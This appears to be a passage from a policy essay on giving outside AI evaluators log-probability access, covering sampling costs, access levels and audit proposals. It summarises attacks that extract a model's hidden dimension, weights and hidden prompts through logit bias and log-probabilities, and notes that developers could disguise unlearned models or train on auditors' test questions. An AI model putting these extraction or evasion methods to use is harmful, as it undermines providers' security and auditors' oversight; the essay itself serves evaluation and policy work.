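When log-probabilities aren't available, evaluators usually sample many replies and count how often the output of interest appears. With plain sampling, estimating a probability of 0.001 with a relative standard error of 20% takes about 25,000 replies, and about a third of such estimates will still be more than 20% off. Getting within 20% of the true value with 95% confidence takes about 96,000 replies.

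Chauvin and colleagues use GPT-4.1 prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At those prices, sampling 25,000 replies to one question costs about $19 if the question and each reply have 50 tokens. Doing the same for the 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set costs $7,500 for each model under comparison. Scoring the 400 true answers once by log-probability would cost about 12 cents at the same prices, if the API allowed it.

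Sampling is much more expensive when the model reasons, though log-probabilities would also save less. At 2,000 output tokens per reply, 25,000 replies to one question cost $600.

Comparing two versions of a model takes more samples than measuring one. Suppose a developer says training has halved the probability of a harmful answer, from 0.001 to 0.0005. An evaluator would need about 47,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

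Some questions can't be answered with any realistic number of samples. In Kaleem's experiments on GPT-2, the true city's log-probability averaged about −9 nats in the never-taught model and −33 or lower in the NPO models. A log-probability of −9 is a probability of about 0.00012, so an evaluator would need about 24,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. If the never-taught model produces the answer a few times in a larger sample and the unlearned model never does, the evaluator can conclude that unlearning pushed it below the never-taught level. But the evaluator can't tell from the counts whether it fell to −12 or to −33, because they would be zero or close to it in both cases.

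Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of replies an evaluator needs to sample, but it requires log-probabilities for supplied text, so it can't be used when an API doesn't provide them. Plain sampling can miss an answer entirely if the provider's default settings exclude low-probability tokens and the customer can't change those settings.

The lack of log-probabilities matters mainly for rare behaviour, since sampling is enough for common behaviour. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can complete a long hacking task will also learn more from watching it try than from the probability of any one reply.

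### Why providers withhold them

The OpenAI guide and the forum reply about Gemini 3.X give no reason for the restrictions, but researchers have shown that log-probabilities can reveal information a provider wants to keep secret.

Closed APIs hide the model's architecture, among other things. The last step of a language model multiplies an internal state of d numbers, where d is the hidden dimension, by a fixed matrix to get one logit per token in the vocabulary. If d is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, every list of 100,000 logits is a combination of the same 4,096 patterns. Someone who collects more than 4,096 such lists can find d by calculating how many independent patterns they contain. According to Ellis et al., two groups, Carlini et al. and Finlayson et al., used this fact in 2024 to recover hidden dimensions through APIs. Carlini et al. also recovered the final matrix,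 up to a rotation or reflection.

Both groups used logit bias to reconstruct the full list of logits, which exposed the architecture. Ellis and colleagues think that providers restricted logit bias in response. The same feature would let an evaluator measure the probability of "Lyon".

Despite the restrictions, Ellis and colleagues showed in July 2026 that the log-probability of each sampled token and the model's response time are still enough to roughly estimate a model's hidden dimension, number of layers and number of parameters. They tested 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Their estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average, and 4 of the 32 were exact. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, their estimates of the number of layers and of parameters were off by about 53%, even with the hidden dimension already known.

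The median attack needed around 400 billion tokens, mostly in prompts, which would cost over $1 million at the GPT-4.1 input price above. It used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the method of Carlini and colleagues, so the restrictions have made the attack far more expensive as well as less accurate. Estimating the hidden dimension also requires some log-probabilities, so it would not work on a model that returns none, such as GPT-6 Astra. Even such a model's size may not stay secret, because Ellis and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Li that estimates the number of parameters from text alone, by testing the model's recall of obscure facts.

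Log-probabilities can also reveal prompts, because the next-token distribution depends on the whole prompt, including any system prompt the provider has hidden. Chauvin and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Morris and colleagues used log-probabilities to reconstruct the text a model had received.

Finally, log-probabilities may help a competitor train a copy. In the toy example "The dog chased", a sampled reply shows only that the model produced "cat". The log-probabilities also show that "ball" was the second most likely word, with a probability of 0.24, and that "car" was a distant third. A model trained to imitate these probabilities learns more from each request than one trained only on the text.

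These are good reasons not to give every customer full distributions and logit bias. They are much weaker reasons to refuse a few evaluators under contract, because the developer can identify them and can limit and log their requests. The developer still runs some risk, since an evaluator could leak what it learns or have its accounts stolen.

### What outside evaluators have received

Evaluators who test a model before its release often get no log-probabilities either. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reviewed published evaluation reports and other sources and found that companies often limit outside evaluators to black-box access, which lets evaluators send prompts and read the replies, sometimes along with the model's reasoning.

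The access given to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is among the better documented. In a 2025 evaluation of an OpenAI model, METR had access to the model's reasoning, and OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings didn't contradict its internal results. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

The lack of log-probabilities is a bigger problem when evaluators have a short deadline. Sampling 25,000 replies to each of 400 questions in a week requires 10 million replies, or more than 16 per second. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who have to use the commercial version of a model may also hit rate limits that prevent statistically significant results.

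In 2025, anyone with an OpenRouter account could get eight log-probabilities per token from xAI's released models, while evaluators testing unreleased models for dangerous abilities often got none. Evaluators did sometimes see things that customers couldn't, such as the model's reasoning.

### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, to give companies and evaluators a common vocabulary.

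| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and replies | Minimal | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal quantities, including log-probabilities | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to internal states, gradients and logits | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or when the decision to release depends on the results |

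Log-probabilities are in the middle group, along with choosing the sampling method and fine-tuning the model on custom data. An evaluator could learn from fine-tuning how to remove a model's safeguards, which is a bigger risk than leaking the model's hidden dimension. A company that objects to fine-tuning might therefore refuse everything in the group, even though it could safely grant log-probabilities alone.

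Charnock and colleagues define log-probability access as seeing the log-probabilities of output tokens, which wouldn't let an evaluator score an answer that the model no longer gives after training. Access to logits, which they list separately, covers every possible next token. An evaluator who had logits and could also set the start of the reply could score a 40-token answer in 40 requests, adding the answer's next token to the reply each time.

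Sampling from earlier checkpoints has been classed as black-box access. To compare a model before and after unlearning, an evaluator also needs grey-box access to log-probabilities from both the checkpoint and the finished model. An agreement that grants log-probabilities for the finished model but only text from the checkpoint would not be enough for KL divergence or Diff Mining.

### Rules and auditing proposals

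The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, it sets at least 20 business days for most evaluations but doesn't define the access in technical terms. What is appropriate may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or more innovative processes, which Charnock and colleagues believe correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. The Code itself doesn't make this link, so a company that withholds log-probabilities from evaluators isn't clearly in breach of it.

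In the same month, January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) made a broader proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They call for independent auditors to verify what AI companies say about safety and security, with "deep, secure access" to non-public information. That could include a model's internals, its training process and interviews with staff. They describe four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor has to take on trust. The lowest, AAL-1, corresponds to the best of current practice, and they recommend it for all frontier developers. They suggest AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

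A log-probability is evidence only about the model that produced it, so an auditor using an API has to trust the company. The company could send the auditor's requests to a different model from the one it sells, or add an adjustment that hides forgotten answers, as in the disguised models that Yang and Yeung built. At the highest level that Brundage and colleagues describe, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. At the lower levels, detailed numbers from an API could give a false sense of security.

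Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, and that automated systems monitor API behaviour between audits. Logprob tracking would suit such monitoring well because it costs little, but the provider would have to return log-probabilities for as long as it sells access to the model.

### Testing without handing over the model

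Developers could give evaluators more information without handing over the model. The simplest way is a special API that lets evaluators request log-probabilities or internal states that ordinary customers can't see, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Other options are secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer whose contents even its owner can't read, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that a result came from a particular model without revealing the model.

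Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue that an effective evaluation must protect both the developer and the evaluator. One reason to protect the evaluator is that a developer who sees the test questions could train a model to pass them.

The more ambitious tools aren't ready for routine use with large models. Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves still need everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that the tools must become more efficient for large computations. Chauvin and colleagues describe a zero-knowledge proof system in which a single proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

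A much simpler interface would help a lot with evaluating unlearning. An evaluator could submit a question and an answer and get back the answer's total log-probability, rounded to the nearest nat. That would easily separate −9 from −33. Rounding would lose little useful information, since the differences that Yang and Yeung found between retraining runs are about as large as the rounding. Rounded totals, with a limit on the number of requests, would presumably reveal far less to an attacker than full distributions. To interpret the totals, the evaluator would still need the same scores from a reference model, which only the developer can provide.
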